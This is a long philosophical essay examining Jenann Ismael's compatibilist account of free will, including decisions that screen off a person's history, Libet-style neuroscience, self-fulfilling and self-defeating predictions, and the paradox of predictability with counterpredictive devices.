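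Premise 3 is harder to reject. Ismael adopts, at least in part, a Humean view, on which laws are patterns in everything that ever happens and do not exist in advance to control events. Our actions are part of the pattern, so they help to make the laws what they are. In a passage that Hoefer quotes from the book, she complains that we then reverse this dependence and treat the laws as "iron rails" that prevent us from acting otherwise. She also distinguishes local laws, which govern how small systems behave alone or in combination, from global laws, which emerge from the history of the universe as a whole, and holds that only the global laws pose the threat.

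Hoefer doesn't see how the distinction helps. He describes a world of particles that have mass and charge and obey Newton's laws of motion and gravity and Coulomb's law of electrical force. These laws are surely local, and they are enough for determinism if we add that the description leaves nothing out. That addition is hardly a law we could help to make. Hoefer points out that we can't bring in disturbances from outside the universe, so their absence isn't something we have all chosen. In his view, once Ismael has rejected premise 2, she doesn't need to challenge premise 3 and can allow the laws any degree of necessity.

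The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that saying our actions are part of the pattern that makes Maxwell's equations laws is very different from saying that I could have acted so that they were not laws. If our choices had that much influence, it would be hard to explain why nobody can choose to outrun a beam of light. Incompatibilists can also adapt their argument. Hetherington, in *So-Far Incompatibilism and the So-Far Consequence Argument*, grants that the original argument is unsound if laws are Humean, and offers a modified version that is supposed to keep its force.

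Other compatibilists deny, in a more limited way, that the laws are fixed. David Lewis argued in 1981 that if a person had acted otherwise, the actual laws would have failed in some small respect shortly beforehand, but the person would not have broken them. Loewer (2020), in *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*, thinks Lewis was on the right track about the Consequence Argument but relied on a defective theory of what would have happened if things had gone differently, and offers a better one.

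Interventionism doesn't let Ismael avoid this choice. In her chapter she writes that, once the initial conditions of the world are given, claims about interventions are "counterlegals", or claims about what would happen in cases contrary to law. She says that the laws leave these cases out and so don't conflict with the claims. But a deterministic law and a fixed initial state together imply that the patient doesn't refuse, rather than merely leaving her refusal out. To imagine her refusing, we have to allow either an exception to the laws or a slightly different past, and cutting the arrows into her decision on a diagram doesn't determine which.

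### Whether an incompatibilist should be persuaded

Deng and Landsman take the book's main claim to be that the consequence argument uses the wrong level of physics, because it appeals to particles and exact laws when freedom depends on large-scale things such as people, records and causes. They admire the book but expect it to persuade hardly any incompatibilists. They predict that incompatibilists will say Ismael is the one who has put the wrong physics into the argument.

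Deng and Landsman also find a tension in what the book says about laws. Ismael compares history to a novel like *Anna Karenina*, which is a tragedy because of what its heroine does, so its being a tragedy doesn't force her to do it. In the same way, Ismael argues, the laws are not in place before we act. But she also defends the block universe, the view that past, present and future events are equally real. If the whole pattern of events exists, it isn't obvious in what sense the laws are not yet in place when we act. Deng and Landsman allow that the two ideas may be compatible, but say that Ismael leaves the reader to work out how.

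In her 2025 reply to her commentators, Ismael says she means only that the future is open from each person's point of view, not that time itself flows or that the universe as a whole is coming into being. She praises Deng's commentary for explaining how her position undermines the usual choice between a universe that unfolds and one that is simply there.

Deng and Landsman also complain that interventionism's relation to physics is obscure. Its mathematics has proved useful mainly in fields such as machine learning, forensic statistics and the social sciences, and it isn't clear what we can learn from it about a world of particles. This is a fair criticism of the book's argument as they describe it. But Ismael depends on interventionism much less in "The Open Universe", where she uses only statistical physics and the effects of an agent's own thinking to try to explain why we can affect the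 future and not the past. She notes that she assumes no direction of causation.

*No Easy Compatibilism* does not discuss Ismael, but it raises a more general difficulty for attempts to escape the argument by changing levels. One of its targets is the philosopher Christian List, who argues that physics may be deterministic while psychology is not, because the same psychological state can go with different physical states that lead to different actions. The article responds with the example of a video game in which two different strings of code could produce the scene now on the screen, one leading to the hero's escape and the other to his capture. Both endings look possible to the player, but only one string is actually running, and a player who found out which would conclude that there was no real alternative.

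The article argues that List and others like him keep both endings open by ignoring some of the facts, which amounts to giving up the fixity of the past or of the laws without admitting it. Ismael's chapter is open to much the same criticism, since it puts the narrow and wide models side by side without saying which model should be rejected. Her book avoids the criticism, if Hoefer reads it correctly, because there she rejects the fixity of both the past and the laws, but she still has to persuade people to accept that. The patient who might have refused is in the same position as the player, because both outcomes are compatible with what anyone could observe of the past but not with the exact past.

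In the 2025 reply, Ismael accepts the entailment. She says that she will never act contrary to the laws and that, in the end, her actions will follow from the data on any Cauchy surface, a slice through the whole of space and time from which deterministic laws fix everything else. But she denies that her action is "already" fixed when she acts, relying on relativity, which limits how much of any such slice can lie in her past.

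She also conceded earlier that some people want more freedom than she can offer. Galen Strawson complained that Dennett's compatibilism doesn't give us the ultimate responsibility for our actions that we are sure we have, since the whole course of our lives may have been settled before we were conceived. Ismael writes that he may be right about what people want. If so, she thinks we should revise our idea of freedom, as physics has made us revise our ideas of space and time. She adds that holding people responsible for their choices needs a separate defence.

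## The decision as the point every path must cross

If the laws and the complete state of the world entail what a person does, the past must affect her action by some route. In "The Open Universe", Ismael shows the route in a causal diagram, where A is the person's history, B is her decision and E is her action. Arrows run from A to B and from B to E, but none runs directly from A to E. C and D are factors that affect the action without passing through the decision, such as mood, hunger, unconscious bias and strength of will, and each has its own arrow to E.

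For the patient with the chronic condition, A might include her cautious temperament, her doctor's advice and her mother's good experience with the same procedure. B is her decision to have the operation, and E is the operation itself. C might be a wave of panic at the hospital door.

Ismael writes that any prediction about your action "has to pass through your decision", and adds, "The only way out, as they say, is through." "Bottleneck" is a convenient label for B's position, but she doesn't use the word in the article or in her reply to its commentators.

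### Screening off, with numbers

B screens off A from E when, once we know B, A tells us nothing more about E. With C and D held fixed, this means that

P(E given A, B) = P(E given B).

Suppose that if the patient decides to have the operation, the chance that she has it is 0.9, since the surgeon may fall ill or she may lose her nerve. If she doesn't decide to have it, the chance is 0.05, since an emergency may leave no alternative. A friend who knows her history thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she will decide to go ahead. The friend should then expect the operation with probability

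0.9 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.645.

If the friend learns about the mother's good experience and raises the 0.7 to 0.8, the answer rises to 0.73. But if the friend hears that the patient has decided to go ahead, the answer is 0.9 with or without the news about the mother, because her experience mattered only as a clue to the decision.

Holding C and D fixed is important. Low spirits, for example, might make the patient less likely both to choose the operation and to go through with it. If she chooses it even though her history suggested she wouldn't, she is probably in good spirits, and so more likely to turn up. Her history would then still help us predict her action after we knew her decision, because it would be evidence about her mood.

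Ismael defines A as the part of a person's history that influences her action by way of her decision. It is therefore true by definition that A reaches E only through B. What could turn out to be false is that A contains most of what matters, and C and D only a little. She accepts that this varies, and mentions people who decide to stop gambling, or to leave an unfaithful lover, and never do. The figures for a gambler might look like this:

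| | Patient: has the operation | Gambler: stops gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if the person decides to | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance if the person doesn't | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Friend's estimate, with the decision at 0.7 | 0.645 | 0.085 |
| Friend's estimate after hearing of the decision | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Like the patient's decision, the gambler's screens off whatever part of his history affects the outcome through it, but it hardly changes what will happen. Screening off history is separate from strongly influencing the outcome, and Ismael needs decisions to do both.

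The gambler also has reason to forecast his own behaviour. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect agents are responsible for managing themselves, which seems to require them to allow for the predictable ways they go wrong. A gambler who knows how his resolutions usually end might give his sister control of his bank account. He would be treating his future weakness as something to expect and prepare for. The future that is open to him in Ismael's sense therefore doesn't include all his future voluntary acts. It includes whether he calls his sister today, but perhaps not whether he would gamble next month with money in his pocket.

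### The chess program's unfinished calculation

The deterministic chess computer in Rovelli's commentary is a simpler case, because it has no moods. In her reply, Ismael considers what happens when a program playing White tries to calculate how a game will go.

If the program isn't playing in that game, the calculation is straightforward. The program starts from the position, works out what White's program will do, then Black's reply, and continues to the end of the game. This works even if White is an exact copy of the program, started in the same state.

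In its own game, the program needs its own first move before it can work out Black's reply. It can calculate what would follow from moving the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, but the search that will determine its move is still running. When it settles on a move, it completes this step of the calculation and also makes its choice, so, as Ismael puts it, "the prediction becomes a decision".

The difficulty returns at every turn, because White's second move depends on Black's reply, which depends on White's first move. Ismael says the game unfolds in steps that a player can't compress. Yet both players can see everything on the board. Each predicts the other's moves from the other's past habits and chooses their own by deliberating, so they differ in which moves their deliberation controls.

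A third computer, if it were fast enough and had both programs and the starting position, could print the entire game before White's first move. Rovelli accepts the general point that if an outside observer had enough data and didn't interfere, they could in principle account for the whole deliberation as a solution of the microscopic laws.

White might try the same approach by running a copy of itself. If it then plays whatever the copy chooses, the copy's search was part of White's own deliberation. If it instead considers the copy's choice as a new fact, it is no longer in the same state as the copy, which lacked that fact, so it may choose differently. Either way, White can't treat the copy's answer as settled independently of its own choice.

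Ismael's claim holds only when the outcome still depends on deliberation. It does not apply, for example, when White's king is in check and only one legal move remains, because the program can then identify its move without any search. People are sometimes in this position too, when all the alternatives are unthinkable or impossible.

### Dominoes, nerves and decisions

Every middle link in a simple causal chain screens off what came before it. In a row of dominoes, once we know that the fifth has fallen, learning about the fourth doesn't help us predict the sixth, yet nobody concludes that the fifth domino has an open future. More of the causes of a person's actions pass through the nerves to her muscles than through her decisions, because habit, hunger and weakness of will also act through those nerves. Screening off therefore can't be what makes a decision special.

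A decision brings together information from many sources, like the ship's map that Ismael called a "causal nexus" in 2010. Unlike a domino's fall, it can depend on almost anything a person believes, including what she expects each option to lead to. The patient chooses the procedure partly because she believes it could cure her. In "The Open Universe", Ismael calls this dependence on expected outcomes the signature of teleology, or goal-directed behaviour.

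A forecast can affect a decision. If we tell the patient that she is going to refuse, she can consider the forecast when she decides, whereas a motor nerve cannot take a forecast into account.

In her chapter on causation and free will, Ismael adds that voluntary action often breaks the correlations between a variable and its earlier causes, because a decision responds to so many things at once that no single earlier fact is a good guide to it. This point is easy to overstate, since a complicated decision process can still give regular results. The 2010 paper calls people "wild cards" whom nobody can predict with precision or certainty, but Ismael's husband can predict her restaurant orders fairly well.

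The same chapter poses a problem for the idea that control lies in the decision. Ismael considers a car that injures a pedestrian. If we hold fixed the weather, the worn tyre, the other driver's poor eyesight and the pedestrian's slow pace, the driver's slow reflexes caused the accident. If we instead hold the reflexes fixed and let the tyre vary, we could blame the tyre. She concludes that "where the locus of control lies will depend on what we hold fixed". By the same reasoning, a psychologist who lets the patient's upbringing vary could locate control in the upbringing.

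Ismael holds that the right model depends on its purpose. The patient can't change her upbringing tonight, so she has good reason to treat her decision as the point where the outcome is settled. But this doesn't show that the decision has that status for everybody.

### Who has to go through the decision

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2024) think that Ismael's argument leaves only the modest observation that a deliberative process can't predict what it will decide except by deciding. "But other processes can", they add, and these might be in a friend's head, in a computer, or even elsewhere in the deliberator's own brain.

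Ismael agrees, as long as the forecast stays secret, but replies that the prediction depends on the action, not the other way round. If the friend predicts that the patient will go ahead, the patient's choice determines whether the friend was right. This is a fair description of the order of events, but an incompatibilist could say the same of a falling rock and a physicist's forecast. The rock can't use the forecast to do something else, so Ismael's reply has to rely on the patient's ability to respond to what she hears.

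"Passing through the decision" could be a claim about causes or about inference. The causal claim is true whoever is watching, because whatever reaches the action by way of the decision has to go through it. The claim about inference is false for outsiders, because they can make predictions without considering anyone's decision. For example, a hospital manager who knows that 64.5 per cent of similar patients have the operation can use that figure to plan the number of beds. The decisions contributed to the statistic, but the manager doesn't have to predict any of them individually.

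The patient can read the same statistic. She could even use it to bet on what she will do, so she can form some expectation about her action without first predicting her decision. But once she has decided, she can learn nothing more from it about her own case, except perhaps how likely she is to fail to follow through. She also can't use it to settle the decision, because it summarises what other people decided, and she still has to weigh the risk of surgery against a lifetime of medicine.

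*Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference between predicting and deciding with a player who may predict that she will lose a match or decide to throw it. Either way she expects to lose, but she arrives at that expectation differently. The article also criticises the idea, inherited from Kant, that the difference comes from two separate standpoints. Ismael's argument doesn't need a second standpoint, because the patient's reasoning about surgery and the friend's forecast are both ordinary physical processes, though only the patient's reasoning settles the matter.

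The friend and the manager can infer the patient's decision from her past, at least with some probability, but she can't substitute such an inference for deliberation while she is deciding. This makes the openness narrower than some of Ismael's phrases suggest. It isn't just a lack of information, though, because a patient who knew as much about herself as the friend does would still have to make up her mind.

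### Whether decisions come too late

The numbers above don't show that the decision causes the action. If an earlier process in the brain produced both the movement and the sense of having decided, people who felt they had decided might still act 90 per cent of the time. The decision would then be like the barometer, reliably indicating what was coming without influencing it, and the diagram should have no arrow from B to E.

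The best-known evidence for this possibility is an experiment that Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983. Volunteers flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movement. Averaged over about forty movements at a time, the build-up began roughly 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active, while the volunteers placed their first awareness of wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before. Many readers concluded that the brain had made the choice a third of a second before the person did.

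Later researchers looked for earlier signals. According to Scientific American's *The Neural Basis of Free Will*, brain scans can predict choices at better than chance up to ten seconds before volunteers know what they will decide. In the best-known study, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) asked people to press a left or right button. Predictions from the scans were correct about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In Ismael's diagram, that early activity could belong to A. It gives an observer a slightly better estimate of B, but a friend can often estimate B much more accurately without a scan.

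The readiness potential may not record a decision. In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that when people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, random fluctuations in brain activity help determine when they move. The activity drifts up and down, and a movement begins when it crosses a threshold. Averaging backwards from many movements gives a smooth rise because it includes only the occasions when the activity reached the threshold. On this account, the early part of the rise doesn't show that a decision has already been made. To test the idea, the researchers interrupted some trials with a click and asked people to move as soon as they heard it. The fastest responses tended to follow a similar build-up, even though the click came without warning and nobody could have planned for it.

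A 2016 experiment by Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people can still stop once the build-up has started. Ten volunteers played against a computer trained to recognise their readiness potentials. After a green light came on, they could win points by pressing a foot pedal whenever they chose. When the computer detected signs of a coming movement, it turned the light red, and anyone who pressed after that lost points. In the last part, the researchers told the volunteers what the computer was doing and asked them to be unpredictable, but their results barely improved.

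The volunteers could often cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun, provided the red light appeared more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. If it appeared later, they began to move anyway, although they sometimes stopped before the pedal was fully down. Ismael writes that a person can overturn earlier expectations about her choice "up until the last second". For a simple foot movement, the limit seems to be about a fifth of a second before the movement starts. The early signal didn't fix the action, since new information could still change it. But the volunteers' failure to outwit the computer also shows that knowing somebody is predicting you is much less useful than knowing what the prediction is.

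Flexing a wrist for no reason is a poor model for a medical decision. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary and important choices by having volunteers choose between pairs of charities. In some trials, the choice could lead to a real $1,000 donation to the preferred charity. In others, both charities would receive $500 whichever button the volunteer pressed. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the important ones.

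This makes it risky to apply Libet's result to decisions like the patient's. It shows that one signal, on which much of the argument had relied, isn't a general sign of the brain deciding before the person does. It doesn't show that conscious thought makes the difference, or that nothing in the brain precedes an important decision, which would be very hard to believe.

Later work has also made the timing less certain. A 2021 meta-analysis by Braun, Wessler and Friese found a pattern broadly like Libet's, but its estimate of the gap between the brain activity and the reported intention was very uncertain and drew on only six studies. Researchers also disagree about whether the readiness potential reflects noise. Travers and Haggard argued in the same year that it reflects an action's internal source rather than uncertainty about the decision.

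A more radical objection is that B doesn't correspond to any separate event in the brain. Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain* presents the case made by one of the university's cognitive neuroscientists against the "sandwich model", in which a decision comes between sensing and acting. The neuroscientist argues that the brain has mechanisms for sensing and acting but none for a separate stage between them. On this view, sensory and motor processes work partly at the same time and select an action together.

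If this is right, then for quick movements B is at best a simplification of a process that is spread out in time and overlaps with the start of E. Ismael could accept that, because her account needs a process that responds to reasons and forecasts, but not one that happens in one place or at one instant. But she couldn't then rely on a sharp moment of decision after which nothing earlier makes any further difference. The objection is weaker in the case of the operation, because the patient may decide on Tuesday and enter the hospital three weeks later. However her brain reached the decision, it has plenty of time to affect what she does.

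The best way to find out whether decisions of this slower kind influence behaviour would be to intervene on them, and psychologists have come fairly close. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in which researchers had changed people's intentions, for example about exercise or smoking, and then measured what they did. On average, the treatments shifted intentions by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour by 0.36. Some of the effect on behaviour may have bypassed the intentions, since a talk about smoking can also frighten people or teach them how to stop. Still, the results are what we would expect if intentions have some influence on action and other factors, Ismael's C and D, often get in the way. For many everyday resolutions, people seem to be somewhere between the patient and the gambler.

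## Predictions that change what they predict

The patient can respond to a forecast of her own decision, which is an example of what Ismael calls interference. Ismael thinks it arises for anything that represents a world while acting in it, so human decisions are only the most familiar case.

### Ignorance, disturbance and interference

In her reply to the commentators, Ismael explains interference by contrasting it with ignorance and disturbance. When a wall blocks our view, we are ignorant of what is behind it, but what is there doesn't depend on what we think. Checking the pressure in a bicycle tyre is an example of disturbance. A little air escapes as we connect the gauge, so the reading is slightly too low. The tyre had a definite pressure beforehand, but we failed to find out what it was.

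A published election forecast is different because it can change how people vote, and so may affect the result it predicts. Better polling wouldn't make the result independent of the forecast, whereas a better gauge would tell us the tyre's original pressure. The election result is what Ismael means by a fact that we can't settle independently of the act of representing it.

In "The Open Universe", Ismael compares interference to reaching for a floating object and pushing it away with the movement of your arm. The image fits disturbance better than interference, because the object had a position before anyone reached for it.

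Zijian Zhu, one of her commentators, asked why we can't say that a person has different views at different times about the same fixed piece of reality. Ismael answers that we can, unless that piece of reality is the person's own representation or something that varies with it. She also says that the instability she has in mind "doesn't even have to do with truth". So it may already be true that a candidate will win, even though the result depends on what the pollster publishes next week. Interference is then a claim about dependence, which is weaker than the claim that there is no fact yet. Ismael sometimes writes as if she had established the stronger claim, as when she says that the future is "not there to be known".

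### A computer that answers questions about itself

Ismael's simplest example is a computer that stores every fact its programmers can collect and answers any factual question by displaying a word on a screen. Somebody asks it whether the word it is about to display is "no". If it displays "no", the correct answer was "yes". If it displays "yes", it has wrongly predicted that it would display "no".

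Ismael says this has the same structure as the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is false". But nobody can say whether the liar sentence is true, whereas anyone in the room can see whether "no" appeared on the screen. Another computer could have predicted it, and the first computer could report it correctly a minute later. Only this computer, at this moment, can't give the right answer, and more data wouldn't help.

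The programmers might make the computer ignore such questions, but if the screen stays blank, the correct answer is "no", and the computer hasn't given it. Ismael adds that the problem is hard to limit to these questions, because the word on the screen affects what a camera in the room records and what a person reading the screen tells other people. If the computer can't predict whether "no" will appear, it can't predict what the camera will record either.

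A small change to the question makes it impossible to get wrong. If somebody asks the computer whether its answer will be "yes", either "yes" or "no" will be correct. If they ask what word it is about to display, any word will be correct. Because the computer would be right whatever it answered, it could choose its answer for the effects it will have. Ismael thinks a decision is a self-fulfilling answer of this kind.

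### Counting the predictions that can come true

Let p be a prediction, and let f(p) be what happens once somebody has made it. The prediction comes true if f(p) = p, that is, if p is a fixed point of f. For the computer, 1 means "yes", 0 means "no", and f(p) is the answer that would have been correct given that it displayed p. With two possible outcomes, there are four ways of responding to a prediction.

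| Response | f(0) | f(1) | Predictions that come true | Question to the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(p) = 1 − p | 1 | 0 | None | Will your answer be "no"? |
| f(p) = p | 0 | 1 | Both | Will your answer be "yes"? |
| f(p) = 0 | 0 | 0 | Only 0 | Is seven an even number? |
| f(p) = 1 | 1 | 1 | Only 1 | Is seven an odd number? |

Most scientific prediction belongs in the last two rows. An astronomer can announce an eclipse as loudly as she likes without affecting the moon.

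Many outcomes come in degrees, and then the situation changes. Suppose that a published forecast gives a candidate a share p of the vote, and that some voters react against whoever seems to be ahead, so that her actual share is

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

If the pollster publishes a forecast of 70 per cent, the candidate gets 38 per cent, and if the forecast is 30 per cent, she gets 62 per cent. A forecast p comes true if it equals the resulting vote share, so p = 0.8 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5. A published forecast of 50 per cent is therefore correct, even though it influences voters just as the others do.

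In 1954, Herbert Simon made this point about elections, and the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made it about social events more generally. They were answering the view that public predictions about society are bound to defeat themselves. If the result varies with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast must come true. The result can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so it must equal the forecast at some forecast from 0 to 1.

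The pollster still has to find the right number, which requires knowing how voters react. If she could publish repeatedly and voters adjusted each time, she could also find it by trial and error. Starting from 70 per cent, the successive results would be 38, 57.2, 45.7 and 52.6 per cent, approaching 50.

Yet a pollster who had to name the winner would be wrong about the same voters. Any forecast above 50 per cent leaves the candidate with less than half the vote, and any forecast below 50 per cent gives her more than half. Whether a public prediction can succeed depends partly on what it predicts. Even a perfectly contrary response, f(p) = 1 − p, has a fixed point at 0.5 if the outcome can take any value between 0 and 1. Every correct prediction is ruled out only if the outcomes have no middle value or the response is discontinuous.

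### The paradox of predictability

A counterpredictive device is a machine built to do the opposite of any prediction of its behaviour that it receives. Ismael's version is a box with two lights that flashes red if it is fed the prediction "green" and green if it is fed "red". Any competent programmer could build one, and the program would be deterministic. In "The Open Universe", Ismael describes a similar device, a switch that goes up or down, and offers to bet $10,000 to $1 that nobody can correctly predict what it will do if they have to reveal the prediction to it.

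Now suppose that somebody connects the box to a natural oracle, a part of the world able to predict every future event from knowledge of the past. The paradox is as follows:

1. In a deterministic world, the laws and the complete state of the world at some past time entail which light will flash.
2. The oracle knows the laws and that state, and can calculate as fast as it likes, so it can work out the colour.
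3. The oracle has to give its prediction to the box before the box acts.
4. The box flashes the other colour.

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even classical physics limits what a predictor inside the world can predict, partly to show that quantum mechanics was less novel in this respect than people thought. Michael Scriven gave the paradox its best-known form in 1965, and Donald MacKay and others also took part in the debate.

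In Scriven's version, the predictor keeps the prediction secret, but a person who wants to avoid being predicted has the same information, repeats the predictor's calculation and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that his argument requires both people to have time to finish their calculations. Either may have enough time against a given opponent, but it doesn't follow that both can have enough time against each other.

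Ismael avoids this problem by making the predictor reveal its answer. The box waits for that answer, so the predictor can take as long as necessary. Her version also shows that the difficulty is not specific to human beings, since the box needs neither a mind nor freedom.

She compares the paradox to puzzles about time travel, using an example from the philosopher of physics John Earman. A rocket fires a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on when, and only when, a sensor has detected the probe returning. So the rocket fires the probe if and only if it doesn't. The oracle and the box produce a similar loop. Under determinism, complete information about the past is also information about the future, and the oracle gives that information to a machine built to make it false.

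Neither case has to end in a contradiction, because the sensor may fail, or the time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather may slip on a banana peel. But if people kept trying, such accidents would have to happen every time, as though somebody had arranged them at the beginning of the universe. Ismael thinks time travel might require such accidents, but that they would be very strange in an ordinary deterministic world, whose laws let us set up the apparatus however we like. She concludes that it was wrong to assume an oracle could exist, since no part of the world could have all the information it would need.

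Ismael considers practical obstacles, such as the energy needed to collect the information, too shallow a reason to rule out the experiment. If determinism allowed the box to receive enough information beforehand to settle the future, she doubts that a limit on heat or energy would be what prevented a paradox.

### Why the predictor gets in its own way

A much more modest predictor than an oracle has the same problem, so ruling out oracles doesn't explain everything. A programmer who wrote the code for the box and understands it completely would simulate the program to work out which light will flash. But the simulation needs her prediction as its input, and that prediction is what she was running the simulation to find. Ismael calls this "a mug's game".

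Ismael argues that the problem arises because "every calculational route" from the data to the flash passes through the prediction itself. To predict the flash, the programmer must first predict what she will predict. Once she has done that, she has a reason to change her prediction, and the change alters the flash. A colleague with the same knowledge who writes his prediction on paper and puts it in his pocket avoids this problem, because he only needs to find out what she is going to say.

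This comparison shows that the programmer can't give the box a correct prediction even if she knows what it will do. She knows how it would respond to either prediction. Suppose she always says "green" when she can't find an answer that will come true. She can then foresee that she will say "green" and that the box will flash red. But if she told the box "red" instead, it would flash green.

So the paradox limits what a predictor can truthfully reveal to the device, which isn't the same as what the predictor can know. Ismael needs these to be the same when a person tries to predict her own choice. They often are, since the patient can't easily believe that she will refuse the operation and keep this belief out of her deliberation. But the box alone doesn't show that she can never do so.

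### Being inside the world

In 2010, Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers explained the paradox differently, by distinguishing between predictions made from outside the universe and predictions made by something inside it. Let U be the state of the universe at the start, P the prediction that an insider reveals, and A what the box does. The laws determine both P and A from U, so P = g(U) and A = h(U) for some functions g and h. For the prediction to succeed, P must also equal A. That makes three equations for two unknowns, so there may be no solution.

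An outside observer's prediction, P*, isn't an event in this universe, so it is a separate unknown. The observer can calculate that the insider will say "green" and that the box will flash red, and then set P* to "red" without the box responding, because P* never reaches it.

Ismael calls their discussion "truly excellent", and the equations express much the same diagnosis as hers. But the problem arises only when making a prediction affects the outcome in such a way that no prediction would come true. Being inside the universe isn't enough to cause it, since the colleague with the piece of paper is inside it too, and his prediction is as physical as the programmer's.

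Rummens and Cuypers also suggest that when an action depends on a prediction of it, there will generally be no correct prediction. The table above doesn't support this. With two outcomes, only one of the four possible responses has no fixed point. The outcome depends on the prediction in two of the four, and one of these has no fixed point while the other has two. With ten outcomes, a response has no fixed point if each prediction leads to one of the nine other outcomes, which is true of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of all possible responses. These figures don't measure how often each kind of response occurs in real life, but they show that a prediction can influence an outcome and still be correct.

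Rummens and Cuypers describe human beings more realistically as having "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions revealed to them. Unlike the box, which can only defy predictions, we sometimes go along with them. A man whose neighbours expect him to help mend a shed may be happy to do it, and may change his mind only if he learns that they have been manipulating him.

### A proof about computer programs

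The paradox also resembles a founding result of computer science, Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program existed, we could write a second program that runs for ever if the first predicts it will stop, and stops if the first predicts it will run for ever. The first program's prediction about the second would be wrong in either case.

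According to Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that this likeness is relevant to solving the paradox. Both arguments connect a predictor to something that reverses its output, as the first row of the table shows. Turing's contrary program is especially close to Scriven's avoider because it computes the verdict itself and doesn't need anyone to reveal it.

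But Turing's theorem covers infinitely many programs, some of which may run forever, whereas the box has two possible inputs and always responds at once, so we can list everything it does. Rummens and Cuypers's account suggests that a predictor still fails because the prediction is one of the physical causes of the flash. Turing's proof seems to be another example of the same pattern, but we don't need it to explain the box.

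Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin, also in 2021, held that there is nothing to explain, because it is logically impossible for a working box to receive a correct prediction of what it will do. Similarly, no barber can shave all and only those villagers who don't shave themselves, and nobody asks what stops the barber from doing so. Dorst finds their case compelling and agrees that we can't demand an explanation, but says we should still prefer to have one. For example, if somebody asks what happens when an unstoppable force meets an immovable object, we can answer that the two can't both exist, but we learn more by discovering that there is no largest possible force, so neither can exist.

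Ismael has a similar reason for going further. We know from logic that a correct prediction, a prediction fed to the box and a working box never all occur together. But we can't work out from logic alone which of them will be missing on a given occasion, or why the colleague succeeds where the programmer fails. Garrett and Joaquin are right that nothing mysterious has to intervene to prevent the contradiction, but the causal explanation is still worth having.

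### A lucky guess

Dorst has a more serious objection to the part of Ismael's solution on which the oracle lacks the information it needs. Perhaps nobody inside the world can know its complete state, but somebody might guess it. If the guess, the laws and the calculation were all correct, the prediction ought to be correct too, but the box would still falsify it. A lack of knowledge can't explain why the guess is sure to fail.

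He illustrates the problem with two colleagues. Avi has made an educated guess about the laws and the complete state of the world at some past time. Trey, who envies her, plans to build a counterpredictive device, use her guess to calculate what it will do, and feed it the result. If he carries out the plan without a mistake, Avi's guess must be wrong, however she revises it. So although she is guessing about things that have already happened, she would have a reason to bake Trey some cookies in the hope that he gives up the plan, because her guess could then be right.

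Dorst's solution is the one that Ismael proposed in her 2016 book and has since dropped. On the Humean view, the laws summarise events, including Avi's guess and what the device does. Dorst compares Avi to someone who must guess which melody a pianist is playing, but can answer only by playing a note that becomes part of the melody. He thinks that if the laws instead existed from the start and governed events, we couldn't explain why Avi couldn't guess them.

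Dorst says his solution works only if the future doesn't exist yet, because otherwise the complete summary would already exist and someone could guess it. He accepts that this view of time is hard to reconcile with relativity, whereas Ismael's later arguments rely on relativity.

Dorst has shown that ignorance of the total state can't be the whole explanation, but Ismael could answer him without adopting his view of laws. Under determinism, the past state that Avi is guessing about also determines what she guesses. If she had guessed differently, that state would have been slightly different too, so she can't try one guess after another while the past stays the same. For her to be right, the past state would have to lead her to guess that very state, then lead Trey to predict correctly and the device to do what he predicted. There is no such state, because the device does the opposite of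 whatever prediction Trey feeds it.

Her guess fails because there is again no fixed point, meaning no prediction that stays true once it affects what it predicts. Nothing in the future has to act backward in time to make the guess wrong. A defender of the consequence argument would resist the idea that the past would have been different, but Ismael is already committed to it.

### Feeding an output back in

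The philosopher Emily Adlam thinks that nature rules out some of these loops. In *The Temporal Asymmetry of Influence is Not Statistical*, Adlam (2023) argues that influence runs in one direction in time because the universe can contain only processes that don't lead to contradictions, and that thermodynamics isn't enough to explain this direction. In her commentary on "The Open Universe", which Ismael quotes, she considers a process that flips a bit, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If we use the output as the input to the same process, the bit has to equal its own opposite. Her rule is that we can use the output of a process only as an input to processes that run in the same direction in time.

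The rule's ban on every loop makes sense if physics lets us combine any two processes, even though not every loop is contradictory. A process that leaves a bit unchanged could feed into itself consistently, but adding a bit-flipper to that loop would make it contradictory.

Ismael doubts that even the bit-flipper leads to a logical contradiction unless it is completely isolated, and no real process is. Something outside it, such as a meteor or a banana peel, can always interrupt it, so there is always some consistent history. If people could build such loops, she would expect strange coincidences rather than contradictions.

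In support, she cites a 1949 paper by John Wheeler and Richard Feynman. They imagined a pellet whose impact sends a signal back in time to close a shutter in the pellet's path. In the consistent history they found, the shutter closes only partway and the pellet strikes a glancing blow, which sends back a signal just strong enough to close the shutter partway. The partial closing is a middle value, like the 50 per cent forecast, so their example doesn't need an accident. Ismael needs the banana peel because her example uses a bit, which has no middle value.

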